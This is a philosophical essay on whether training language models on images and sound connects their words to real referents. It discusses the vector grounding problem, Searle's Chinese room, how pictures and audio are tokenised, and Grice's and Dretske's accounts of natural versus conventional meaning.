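# Are images and audio only more data? Whether pictures and sound connect AI models to the things they depict

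## The argument and its three readings

A large language model is a program that adjusts itself, using an enormous collection of writing, until it predicts reasonably well which piece of text comes next. Many newer models also learn from photographs and sound recordings. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree over whether this extra material changes what a model's words are about. For example, a model trained only on text might write fluently about dogs, from their breeds to the smell of a wet spaniel. If its developer then trains it further on a billion captioned photographs, many of which show dogs, is its word "dog" now about dogs in a way that it was not before?

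Many people would say that adding pictures of dogs to a model's training data connects it to dogs, since it has then in some sense seen them. Opponents reply that a stored photograph is a string of numbers, just as a stored sentence is, and that more numbers don't connect the model to any animal.

A *referent* is the thing in the world that a word, a picture or an internal state is about; the referent of "Paris" is the city. A model's *training archive* is the stored collection of text, images and recordings it learns from. Software splits the archive into *tokens*, which may be pieces of words, patches of images or short slices of sound, each coded as numbers. The model then represents each token internally by an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. During training on text, the model uses the embeddings to estimate how probable every possible next token is, compares the estimate with the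 actual next token, and adjusts its settings to make that token slightly more probable. Over billions of words, words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, so "dog" is closer to "puppy" than to "carburettor". A *vision-language model* learns from both images and text.

Readers take a language model's word "dog" to be about dogs, but it is less clear whether the word is about dogs independently of its readers. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) mentions ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form words. The tracks are about something only because a person reads them that way, which philosophers call *derived intentionality*. A photocopier's output is also about something because of a person, in this case the author who meant something by the original text. But a language model composes sentences that nobody has written before, so their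 meaning can't simply be credited to an author. If those sentences are about dogs independently of any reader, something in the model's own relation to dogs must make them so.

### Why text alone seemed too little

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unknown characters with more unknown characters, so the learner can keep looking things up forever without reaching a horse or a river. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and he had in mind the AI programs of the time, which manipulated discrete symbols by explicit rules. Embeddings are less arbitrary than those symbols, because the way people use a word shapes its embedding. But an embedding's closeness to that of "puppy" is still a relation between two lists of numbers, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the problem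 returns for modern models as a "vector grounding problem". Both versions draw on the intuition that a symbol's meaning cannot consist only of other symbols, which many people feel, as the cognitive scientist Trott observes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the worry its best-known recent form in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, talk by telegraph over an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Bender and Koller expected the imposture to break down over unfamiliar objects, for instance when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop this prediction, since language models often give plausible answers to just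 such requests, and they allow that the castaways might never notice. The thought experiment survives the change as a point about reference. However good the replies, the octopus's signal for "coconut" seems to depend only on other signals, and coconuts never come into it. (Coelho Mollo and Millière set the story up in order to resist it. They think that a text-trained model can refer after all.)

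Banks and Connell (2022), in *Multi-dimensional sensorimotor grounding of concrete and abstract categories*, describe the reasoning that words cannot get their meaning solely from one another, and must draw it from a more direct, non-symbolic format that relates to experience of the things they refer to. A photograph seems to be such a format, so pictures look like the obvious remedy. According to Manea and Libovický (2025), in *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey*, this hope was an important motive for early vision-language research, whose proponents believed that images could give a model referential grounding in the real world and text could not. The same survey cites substantial counter-evidence to the stronger view that nobody can learn meaning without direct experience of the world. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language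 Similarly?*, still present models that combine language with vision or sound as a "potential solution".

Suppose the castaways also send photographs down the cable, scanned line by line into pulses. The octopus notices that the signal for "coconut" tends to arrive with certain kinds of picture pulses. If it could put the pictures on a screen and look at them, it would seem to gain a great deal, but the gain would depend on its eyes and a lifetime of looking at things. If it only handles pulses, it has found one more regularity in the signals. John Searle replied in this way in 1980 to the suggestion that a computer would understand Chinese if it sat inside a robot with a camera. A model at the start of its training is in the same position as the octopus without a screen, and people disagree about whether training can get it out of that position.

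### Five things called grounding

Part of the disagreement is verbal, because researchers use "grounding" for several different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

| Notion | What it connects | The case of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing in the world that it is about | "dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | a word's representation and representations of sensing or acting in the same system | "dog" and an internal image of a dog |
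| Relational | a word's representation and those of other words | "dog" and "pet", "furry" |
| Communicative | the interpretations of two speakers | two people make sure they mean the same animal |
| Epistemic | words and a store of information | "dog" and a database of facts about dogs |

Only referential grounding connects representations to something other than more representations. The journal version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), defines it as the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it refers to, and calls it the only kind of grounding essential to solving the problem. The argument proceeds by eliminating the other four kinds. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, matched a patient's symptoms against stored rules about blood infections, but those rules were also representations, and what made them about infections still needs explaining.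 Two speakers who adjust their use of "dog" to match each other's must each already have something that the word expresses.

Relational grounding fares a little better. Someone who learns that bachelors are unmarried men has learned something about the word "bachelor", and the meaning of a word like "and" may consist entirely of the inferences it permits. Inferences are not enough for "dog". In the 2023 text, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that indefinitely many networks of representations could be internally coherent, so something besides coherence has to pick out the network that fits the actual world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives relational grounding a larger role, as the means by which a text model might come to refer at all. On its account, people use words to refer, this use leaves patterns in the language, and training turns those patterns into stable numerical relations.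 Even then, the connection to the world starts with the people who use the words. Cojocariu (2026) holds in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, but agrees that referential grounding is the notion that matters.

Training on captioned photographs most clearly provides sensorimotor grounding. CLIP, an influential vision-language model from 2021, learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts by *contrastive training*, which pulls the embeddings of an image and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. After training, the embedding of the caption "a dog" lies near the embeddings of dog photographs, but all of these embeddings are lists of numbers inside the model.

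Jones and colleagues show how to measure such a link. They took pairs of sentences that imply a visible or audible feature without naming it. For example, an eagle in the sky has its wings spread, while an eagle in the nest has them folded. They then checked whether a model's embedding of each sentence was closer to the embedding of a matching picture or sound than to that of a mismatching one. For ImageBind, a model that places text, images, audio and three other kinds of input in one shared space, the matching item was reliably closer for shape and colour, but not for orientation, apparent size or loudness. This is good evidence about how closely words and pictures are linked inside a model, but even perfect results on all five features would not have settled whether the embedding of an eagle picture is about eagles.

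*A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics (2023)* makes the corresponding point about mapping one embedding space onto another. A good fit between the two spaces means they have similar structures, but the paper argues that structural similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

Pictures may still help. If the model's internal state for dog pictures were already about dogs, linking the word "dog" to that state might well give the word its referent. One could argue that the state is about dogs because an internal image resembles what it depicts. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the resemblance would then ground the image, and the link between word and image would only extend that grounding to the word. The sensorimotor link therefore shifts the question from how the word refers to dogs to how the picture does, without answering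 it.

In a 2023 text, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an extreme case. An implant, the "sensorigraph", records everything its wearer sees, hears and does from birth, and a network learns from millions of these recordings to predict what comes next in such a recording. The network's words would be richly connected with sights, sounds and movements, giving it as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could ask for. Yet it would have learned only from recordings of other creatures' dealings with the world, and the claim that its states were about anything beyond the recordings would still need an argument. They grant that such recordings seem closer to the world than sentences are, but treat this as a difference of degree.

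### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in place, one can set the argument out as follows.

1. Links among representations do not by themselves make any of them about a thing in the world.
2. In a training archive, pictures and sound recordings are numbers, as sentences are.
3. Training on captioned pictures gives a model new links among the numbers that code pictures, and between those numbers and the numbers that code words.
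4. Nothing else about the pictures supplies a tie to the world that text lacked, neither the way they came into existence nor what training makes the model do with them.
5. Therefore, after training on pictures, the model's word "dog" is no more about dogs than it was before.

The conclusion does not follow without premise 4, which is easy to leave out when summarizing the argument. Premises 1 to 3 show only that the new *links* are not enough.

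The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the model before and after without establishing whether "dog" referred to anything to begin with. A sceptic will accept it and add that the word isn't about anything in either model. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept something close to it for the opposite reason. They hold that pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and that some models achieve reference from text. One of their examples is Flamingo, a vision-language model whose developers kept a finished language model frozen and trained a connection from an image-processing component into it. If the developer in the opening case works this way, the language model's own settings for "dog" do not change. The word keeps whatever reference it had, and on their account the connection to the image component adds none.

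### Format, origin and use

People who say that images are only more data may mean any of three things, and different evidence bears on each.

The *claim about format* is that all input is numbers, and that this alone decides the matter. The first part is hard to fault as a description of the machinery. Manea and Libovický explain that a widely used type of image encoder cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence of tokens, much like words. But two items in the same format can differ in what connects them to things, which is enough to refute the claim. A seismograph trace and a child's scribble are both ink on paper, but only the trace is connected to earthquakes. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a blog post in which Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise their paper, asks how the electrical potentials and chemical compounds inside a human skull come to mean anything. If a common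 internal format ruled out reference, it would rule it out for people too.

The *claim about origin* is that archived images come no more directly from things than text does. It concerns *causal contact*, a chain of causes running from a thing to a representation of it, and how direct the chain must be is disputed. Refuting the claim would require finding a difference between the chains for images and text and showing that it matters for reference. An obvious candidate is that a writer's mistakes about what she saw pass into her text. A walker who mistakes a fox for a dog will write "dog" in her diary, while her camera records the fox. Someone could also defend the claim without helping the sceptic, by arguing that text is well connected to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in their post that text "bears the world's imprint", because creatures who live in the world produce it. If they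 are right, images may have no great advantage in origin simply because text was already connected to the world.

On the *claim about use*, the model does nothing that makes the pictures' causal link to things count, however good that link is. Coelho Mollo and Millière come close to this in their treatment of CLIP. They accept that a causal chain runs from real scenes through cameras and photographers to CLIP's internal states. But they require both an informational link to the thing and a history of selection for carrying that information. They have doubts about the training because it rewards the model only for matching images with captions. The 2023 critique of cross-modal alignment makes the more categorical claim that the system's vectors cannot have the right historical relations to their supposed referents. A counterexample would be a model in which training preserved an internal state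 because it carried information about dogs. If a fox set off that state, the state would be in error whatever the caption said. The claim about use seems the most serious of the three, since it can be true even if the other two are false.

### Understanding and consciousness

Whether the word "dog" has a referent is a separate question from whether a model understands the word or has any experience when it processes a photograph of a dog. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and Coelho Mollo and Millière regard them as representing edges, though no one supposes that the cells understand edges or are aware of them. In response to their blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. If the objection is about understanding, it does not count against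 their thesis, because they do not claim that models understand anything. Stegemann also has a deeper objection, that no causal relation can make one thing be about another. If he is right, causal relations cannot make the cells in the visual cortex represent edges either.

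## Pictures and sound as numbers

Suppose someone photographs a dog in a park and posts the picture online, and a developer later adds it to a training archive. The claim about format is correct, since the picture reaches the model as a list of numbers. Going through the conversion step by step helps us judge whether that alone disconnects the model from the dog.

### From light to model input

Light from the dog passes through the phone's lens and lands on a sensor, a grid of perhaps twelve million tiny wells that build up electric charge in proportion to the light reaching them. The wells can't distinguish colours, so the manufacturer puts a red, green or blue filter over each one, usually with twice as many green filters as red or blue. Each well measures one colour, and software estimates the other two from the neighbouring wells, so two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture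 are estimates. The software also rounds each value to one of 256 levels.

The phone then compresses the picture, often as a JPEG file. JPEG software separates brightness from colour, usually stores the colour at a lower resolution, and divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each block as a mixture of smooth and rapidly varying patterns, then rounds the amount of each pattern. It rounds the finest patterns most coarsely because people barely notice when those are missing. This may remove some of the texture of the dog's coat.

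Next the developer's software shrinks the picture. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, so the software might crop the left and right edges of a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph to make it square, then shrink it from 3,000 pixels a side to 224. Each new pixel replaces about 180 old ones. If the dog was on the far side of the park and 100 pixels wide, it is now seven or eight pixels wide, too small for anyone to tell its breed.

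A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values for each pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The vision transformer, an image-processing design that Google researchers introduced in 2020, cuts the picture into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels on a side. Each of the 196 patches has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values, so together they hold the same 150,528 numbers in a different order. The model multiplies each patch's values by a table of numbers that it adjusts during training to get the patch's embedding, then adds another list of numbers to mark the patch's place in the grid. In the standard small version, the embedding also has 768 entries, so this step need not lose any information.

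The number of a text token is only its position in a list. If "dog" is entry 5,000 and "seldom" is entry 5,001, the closeness of the two numbers means nothing. The values in an image patch, however, are measurements, so a slightly brighter coat produces slightly larger numbers. Saying that everything is tokens leaves out this difference in format, although engineers can remove the difference.

Chameleon, a model from Meta (2024), reads and produces both text and images. A separate network condenses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a 32 by 32 grid, with a list of numbers in each cell. It then replaces each list with the position of its nearest match in a fixed catalogue of 8,192 entries. The picture becomes 1,024 whole numbers of 13 bits each, since 2¹³ is 8,192. These image codes share a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens with Chameleon's pieces of words. The developers trained the condensing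 network so that another network could rebuild the picture from the codes, and any detail lost in this process never reaches the model. They reported that pictures containing a lot of text were rebuilt poorly.

Sound can be turned into numbers in the same way. A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures the voltage at regular intervals. At 24,000 measurements a second, it cannot capture frequencies above 12,000 hertz. EnCodec, a neural audio codec that Meta researchers published in 2022, turns the measurements into 75 short frames a second. At one setting, it describes each frame with eight codes, each from a list of 1,024, so one second of rain becomes 600 whole numbers. The first code for each frame gives a rough version of it, and each later code corrects part of the remaining error.

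| Input | Before coding | What the model receives | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, as patches | 150,528 values | 196 patches of 768 values | none |
| Photograph of 512 × 512 pixels, as Chameleon's codes | 6,291,456 bits | 1,024 codes of 13 bits (13,312 bits) | about 470-fold |
| One second of sound at 16 bits a measurement, as EnCodec's codes | 384,000 bits | 600 codes of 10 bits (6,000 bits) | 64-fold |

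Developers use both methods. Most openly documented vision-language models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL (2025), use patch embeddings. Many now accept pictures at close to their original size, so they lose less detail to shrinking. Discrete codes are more common in models that also generate pictures or speech, because such a model can predict the next code just as it predicts the next piece of a word. Models that take in audio but don't generate it often start from a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each pitch over time. The companies behind the leading commercial models rarely publish this part of their designs.

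A developer can give a model a photograph of a dog as brightness values or as positions in a catalogue. Either way, the numbers come from the same photograph, so it would be odd if only one method connected the model to the dog. The choice does affect how much can be learned, because a model can't learn about the dog's markings from codes that leave them out.

### A camera in the Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, gave the best-known argument that turning the world into symbols adds no understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he hands back answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.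 Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself be enough for understanding.

One response, which Searle associates with Yale, was to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the characters that reach him now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the camera's output reaches him as binary digits on a ticker tape, which is close to what happens in a modern model. If the tape carried the 150,528 values of the dog photograph, he would need about 116 million multiplications just to turn the 196 patches into embeddings. He would learn nothing about dogs from this work, which would take him more than three and a half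 years at one multiplication a second.

Searle was arguing against the view that the right program is enough for a mind. He pointed out that the robot reply tacitly gives up this view, because it adds causal relations with the outside world to the program. People who expect pictures to ground a model's words can agree with him. They think pixel values help ground the word "dog" if a dog caused them, which doesn't require pixel values to be a special kind of number.

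The man's ignorance is also weaker evidence about reference than about understanding. If someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, it might mention an old friend in front of the camera, whereas the man, if someone phoned him and asked in English, would complain about being shut in a room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers this contrast as evidence that any understanding in the robot wouldn't be the man's. If so, his failure to connect the digits with the friend doesn't rule out that something in the robot is about the friend.

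The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a related objection, that the characters in the room are Chinese writing and have meanings whether or not the man knows them. Searle replied that the characters get those meanings from the Chinese speakers outside, so their intentionality is derived. This seems right for the characters, but the digits from the camera aren't anybody's words, so if they are about the scene, it must be for some other reason.

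The philosopher Jerry Fodor suggested a reason in a commentary published alongside Searle's article. He agreed that running a program isn't enough, but thought a computer's internal states might be about things if the right causal links connected them to those things. A man inside the robot looking up rules may be the wrong kind of link. Fodor accused Searle of inferring from the failure of this one link that every link would fail. He admitted he couldn't say which links were the right ones.

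Searle answered that he could repeat the thought experiment with any link Fodor liked. The man who handles the symbol for egg foo yung won't know what it means, no matter how it is connected to egg foo yung, unless he is aware of the connection. Searle argued that a purely causal link gives the symbol no interpretation. If the link does produce an interpretation in someone's mind, that interpretation is separate from both the link and the symbol, and is what gives the symbol its meaning.

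The first half of the dilemma assumes what Fodor denies. On a causal theory, a state is about egg foo yung because it has the right causal link to it, whether or not anyone notices the link. A child who learns the word "dog" needn't know about the chain of causes running from dogs to her brain. Searle could fairly reply that, unlike the man, she is at least aware of dogs. But her awareness is already about dogs, so it can't be the starting point for explaining how anything comes to be about dogs. Fodor's argument is also incomplete, because he said there was a right kind of link but didn't describe it. By 1991 he had largely moved to a different objection, that a process with a man in the middle doesn't count as running the program. Searle called this objection "perhaps the most desperate" criticism of his argument.

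Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem, thought that Searle had overlooked the camera itself. Turning light into signals is a physical process, and nobody can carry it out by following rules for symbols. Similarly, a computer can take over the part of a thermostat that compares two temperatures, but it can't replace the thermometer or the furnace. The man in the room can therefore do the program's work but not the camera's. If he receives only the camera's output, he is standing in for part of the robot, and his ignorance tells us little about the whole. If he does the camera's job as well, by looking at the scene, he sees the dog. (Harnad later argued that even a robot whose symbols connect with the world would lack something, namely the feeling of understanding.)

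Harnad's point is a stronger argument for a robot than for a model trained on an archive. The robot's camera is part of the robot, but the phone that photographed the dog was never part of the model and may have taken the picture years before training began. The model receives only what the man receives on his tape. One can reply that the numbers still depend on how the phone recorded the light from the dog, but this reply relies on where the numbers came from, not on their format.

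### Nerve impulses

Brains are in a similar position to the man with the tape, because no light gets past the retina. Cells there convert it into electrical changes, and about a million nerve fibres carry impulses from each eye to the brain. These impulses are much like those from the ears and skin. The eye also discards a lot of information, since it has more than a hundred million light-sensitive cells but only about a million fibres. Yet people do think about dogs, so putting sights and sounds in the same format can't rule out reference to the things they depict, as Kryszak's question about the human skull suggested.

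Nerve impulses don't seem to be marked with their source either. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported an experiment on ferrets in which surgery soon after birth had caused nerve fibres from the eye to grow into a pathway that normally serves hearing. When the grown ferrets were shown flashes of light whose signals only this pathway could carry, they responded as they had learned to respond to lights, not sounds.

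The inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly applied Searle's argument to brains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that a brain works by changing neurotransmitter concentrations and by other mechanisms that mean nothing in themselves. Reasoning like Searle's would therefore show that brains can't understand anything.

Searle's article gives him grounds to deny that nerve impulses and pixel values are on a par. Some critics had suggested a program that copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by imagining a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes would have the same pattern of activity as the brain, but Searle thought it obvious that neither they nor the man would understand Chinese. He wrote that what matters about the brain is the actual properties of the synapses, not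 their "formal shadow". In his view, impulses are events in an organ whose biology produces meaning, whereas the number 150 in an image file is a mark that people treat as a brightness.

This may be right about brains, but it abandons the claim about format. If biology makes the difference, a computer lacks the necessary biology whether it is processing poems or photographs. Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out another awkward consequence in 1980. If surgeons replaced a woman's brain cells one at a time with chips that responded to every input exactly as the cells did, she would go on talking as before, yet on Searle's view she might at some point stop meaning anything by her words. Searle allowed that other materials might do what brains do and called this an empirical question, but he didn't explain in his article how to find out which ones can.

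Searle could also refuse to discuss whether people's thoughts are about anything. When critics asked how he knew that other people understand, he said that cognitive science presupposes minds, just as physics presupposes physical objects. But the argument from nerve impulses depends on the same presupposition, so this reply would help his opponents.

The comparison with brains removes one reason to deny that models refer to things, but it gives no reason to think they do. Many other differences between brains and models might matter. For instance, when a woman sees a dog, the impulses from her eyes usually arrive while the dog is still there, and she can walk over to it.

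### Scrambled photographs

A photograph of a dog looks like a dog, which may seem to set it apart from a sentence. To test this, suppose a developer shuffles the pixels of every photograph in the archive by one fixed rule. The rule assigns a new place to each of the 50,176 pixels, so that the top left pixel, for example, always moves to row 90, column 17. Every picture now looks like television static. The archive keeps its format and size, and anyone who knows the rule can restore every picture.

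A learner that doesn't know the rule can nearly restore them too. In ordinary photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours because they often show the same surface, and pixels further apart are less alike. The learner measures how closely the values at two positions rise and fall together across many photographs. It does this for all 1.26 billion pairs of positions, or for a manageable sample, and then draws a map that places strongly related positions close together. The map reproduces the original layout, except that it may be rotated or mirror-reversed, because neither change affects which pixels are neighbours.

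David Pierce and Benjamin Kuipers used this idea in 1997 for a simulated robot. Their program received streams of numbers from the robot's sensors, with no information about what the sensors measured or where they were. It compared the streams to work out how the distance sensors were arranged around the robot's body, and tried out motor commands to learn how the robot could move. In 2007, Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues applied a similar method to images with shuffled pixels. They found that about a thousand images were enough to recover the approximate relative positions of about a thousand pixels.

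A milder shuffle, which rearranges only the 768 values inside each patch and does so in the same way for every patch, makes no difference to what a vision transformer can learn. If the entries in the table of numbers that turns patches into embeddings are reordered to match, the embeddings come out exactly the same, even though the patches would look scrambled to a person.

So a model gets nothing from the fact that a photograph looks like a dog to a person, which undermines the most natural reason for thinking pictures are special. But "just numbers" is also a poor description of the archive. The learner can undo the shuffling only because surfaces in the world are mostly continuous and a lens sends light from neighbouring points to neighbouring wells. If the developer used a new random shuffle for each picture, the archive would still consist of numbers from cameras that people had pointed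 at dogs, but a learner could get little from a picture except how much of each colour it contained.

Recovering a sensor's layout also falls far short of referring to dogs. Once the layout is recovered, further statistical analysis might sort the pictures into groups, including one that contains all the pictures of dogs and no others. But philosophers dispute whether structure alone can determine what such a group is about.

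Two image files can be identical down to the last bit and still differ in origin, as the seismograph trace and the child's scribble do. One might come from a phone pointed at a dog, and the other, by a very unlikely accident, from a random number generator. A model has to process them in the same way. The claim about format is right that the difference appears nowhere in the numbers, but the difference may still matter to what the numbers are about.

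## Natural information and conventional meaning

A hiker can learn of a forest fire from smoke above the trees or from a companion who shouts "Fire!" Smoke indicates fire because fires reliably produce it, and it did so before anyone existed to notice. The word "fire" means fire only because English speakers use it that way. *Natural information* is what one event indicates about another because the two are reliably connected, and *conventional meaning* is what a sign means because its users treat it that way. Photographs seem to carry natural information, as smoke does, while sentences seem to have conventional meaning. If so, an image file gets natural information from its origin that a text file lacks, even though a model receives both as numbers.

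### Spots and bus bells

In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice compared two uses of the verb "mean". A doctor might say that a patient's spots mean measles, and three rings of the bell on a bus meant that the bus was full. If the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. But the three rings still meant that the bus was full, even if the conductor was wrong and half the seats were empty. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the rings non-natural.

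Another difference is that the conductor meant something by the rings, or at least should have, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots. We can also quote what the rings meant ("the bus is full"), but it would be odd to say that the spots meant "he has measles". Grice avoided the word "conventional" because some gestures have non-natural meaning without following a convention. For words, non-natural and conventional meaning are much the same.

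Grice also compared photographs with drawings. In his example, a man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. Mr X would become suspicious even if he had found the photograph lying in his room, so it hardly matters whether he recognises what the man is trying to do. If the man draws the scene instead, it matters a great deal, because Mr X has to realise that the man is informing him of something and not just doodling. Grice concluded that the drawing has non-natural meaning and the photograph doesn't. Roughly, he thought a person means something by a sign if he intends it to affect an audience by getting them to recognise that intention.

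### Information as probability

Fred Dretske gave natural information an exact definition in a 1981 book, and Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restated it. A signal r carries the information that a thing s has the property F if and only if

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

P(A | B) is the probability of A given B, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left only if the reading makes this certain. It can carry this information even if nobody looks at it. The connection must also be more than a coincidence. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about its own room, but not about a room across town at the same temperature, because a change in that room would not affect the reading.

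Dretske had three reasons for insisting on certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an animal is a dog (0.91) and the information that it is brown (0.91), but not that it is a brown dog, since the probability of both could be as low as 0.82. Second, information would be lost in copying, which conflicts with his xerox principle that a perfect copy of a perfect copy carries whatever the original carried. If each copy preserves the fact with a probability of only 0.91, and later errors never cancel earlier ones, the probability falls to 0.83 after two copies and below 0.4 after ten. Third, he thought any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the link between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, the probability of red is 0.94, but nobody can know from the mixture alone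 that the ball is red.

The xerox principle matters for a training archive because every photograph in it is a copy of a copy. If the principle is right, the number of times a photograph has been copied doesn't matter in itself, and the photograph loses only the information that rounding, compression and shrinking remove.

Few signs are certain, however, and Suppes's central objection to Dretske's theory, in *Probability and information*, was that it demands certainty. Doorbells ring for visitors, but also for children who press the button and run away. Dretske could treat some conditions, such as sound wiring, as a fixed background. Scarantino replies, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, that the children aren't part of any fixed background, and that most of the signs people and animals rely on have similar exceptions.

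Later theories therefore let a sign carry information if it merely makes something more probable. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, points out that a sign can often occur together with something without making it more probable. If it rains on 70 per cent of the days when a barber whistles and just as often when he doesn't, his whistling carries no information about rain. Animals respond to this difference. Robert Rescorla gave rats a shock with 20 per cent of tones and none at other times, and they learned to connect the two almost as strongly as rats can. When shocks were just as likely without the tone, the rats hardly learned the connection.

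These theories disagree about what else to require. Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea require a reason for the correlation, such as a causal link, while Brian Skyrms counts any change in probability, including a decrease. Millikan also treats natural signs as local. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that the same tracks may be signs of quail in one area and of pheasants in the next, so an animal that relies on them has to know which area it is in.

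They also disagree about false alarms. If a child rings the bell and runs away, Millikan would deny that the ring carries information about a visitor, because it didn't come about in the usual way. Shea's account seems to imply that it carries false information. *Information Without Truth* (Scarantino and Piccinini, 2010) holds that an ordinary ring carries the information that there is *probably* a visitor, which is true even if the doorstep is empty. This version works well for signs with known error rates.

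### Two records of the rain

Suppose it rains at noon on 20 per cent of days in a town. A fixed camera photographs the square at noon, and a shopkeeper keeps a diary. The photograph looks rainy on 95 per cent of wet days and on 2 per cent of dry ones, when a street cleaner is hosing the square. The shopkeeper writes "Rain at noon" on 80 per cent of wet days, because she sometimes forgets, and on 5 per cent of dry ones, because she sometimes mixes up the days.

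In 1,000 days there are 200 wet noons and 800 dry ones. The camera takes 190 rainy-looking frames on the wet days and 16 on the dry days, so the probability of rain given such a frame is 190/206, or about 92 per cent. The same calculation for the diary gives 160/200, or 80 per cent. Scarantino measures how much information a sign carries by dividing the probability given the sign by the probability without it and taking the base-2 logarithm, so a sign that doubles the probability carries one bit.

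| Record | Wet days (of 200) | Dry days (of 800) | Probability of rain given the record | Information about rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy-looking frame | 190 | 16 | 92% | 2.2 bits |
| "Rain at noon" | 160 | 40 | 80% | 2.0 bits |

Neither record meets Dretske's condition, but both raise the probability of rain well above 20 per cent, so both carry natural information according to the weaker theories. The camera raises it more only because of the error rates in the example. A careful weather observer who recorded rain at 98 per cent of wet noons and 0.5 per cent of dry ones would raise the probability to 98 per cent.

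The records differ in how they depend on the rain. Light from the square forms the frame whatever the shopkeeper thinks about the weather. Her entry depends on her noticing the rain, remembering it, deciding to mention it and using "rain" as other English speakers do. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "rain" and "snow" next year, her entries for rainy days would change but the frames wouldn't.

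### Iconic and arbitrary signs

The frame also carries information about more than whether it rained. Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, compares telling someone that a cup has coffee in it with showing them a photograph. The speaker needn't say how much coffee there is, but the photograph shows roughly how much, along with the size, shape and colour of the cup. Similarly, someone can say that a yellow ball is between a red ball and a blue ball without saying whether the red or the blue one is on the left, but a picture has to show one of them there.

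Dretske says a signal carries a fact in digital form if it carries nothing more specific about the thing in question, and in analog form if the fact comes as part of something more specific. The written entry "Rain at noon" carries the fact of rain in digital form. A camera frame carries the same fact in analog form if it also shows reliably which of four equally common strengths the rain had. That adds two bits that the entry leaves out, and the frame may also show puddles and umbrellas.

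A photograph is an *iconic* sign, meaning that its parts and features correspond to those of the thing it depicts. A taller dog at the same distance makes a taller shape in the photograph. Words are mostly *arbitrary*. "Dog" is no better suited to dogs than the French "chien", and people use it because earlier speakers did. On Millikan's account, conventions in general are patterns that people copy because of precedent, although another pattern might have served equally well.

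Signs can be iconic without being natural signs, and the reverse.

| | Iconic | Not iconic |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sign, whether or not anyone means anything by it | photograph, footprint | smoke, measles spots |
| Sign by which someone means something | drawing | word |

A cloud may look like a dog without carrying information about any dog. Conversely, if a developer shuffles the pixels of photographs by one fixed rule, the photographs carry the same information as before, even though they no longer look like their subjects. Dretske imagines a buzzer that sounds only when a scene is exactly as a certain picture shows it. The buzzer carries the same information as the picture but doesn't look like anything in the scene.

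Harnad proposed grounding symbols in "iconic representations" of the shapes that objects project onto a system's sensors. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that internal images still need a link to the world. For photographs, natural information is an obvious candidate for that link.

### The argument for pictures

The case for adding pictures to a model's training data might then go as follows.

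1. A photograph carries natural information about many features of a scene, whatever anyone believes or means.
2. A sentence is connected with its subject only by convention.
3. A model with nothing but text can't use that convention to get from words to things, because it has only more words to go on.
4. A model can learn from the natural information in photographs without knowing any convention.
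5. Therefore, photographs offer a model content that text cannot.

Premise 1 is fairly secure. Cohen and Meskin argue in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* that photographs as a type carry information about the visible properties of their subjects. They understand information in terms of objective probability, so a photograph can carry it even if nobody believes it does.

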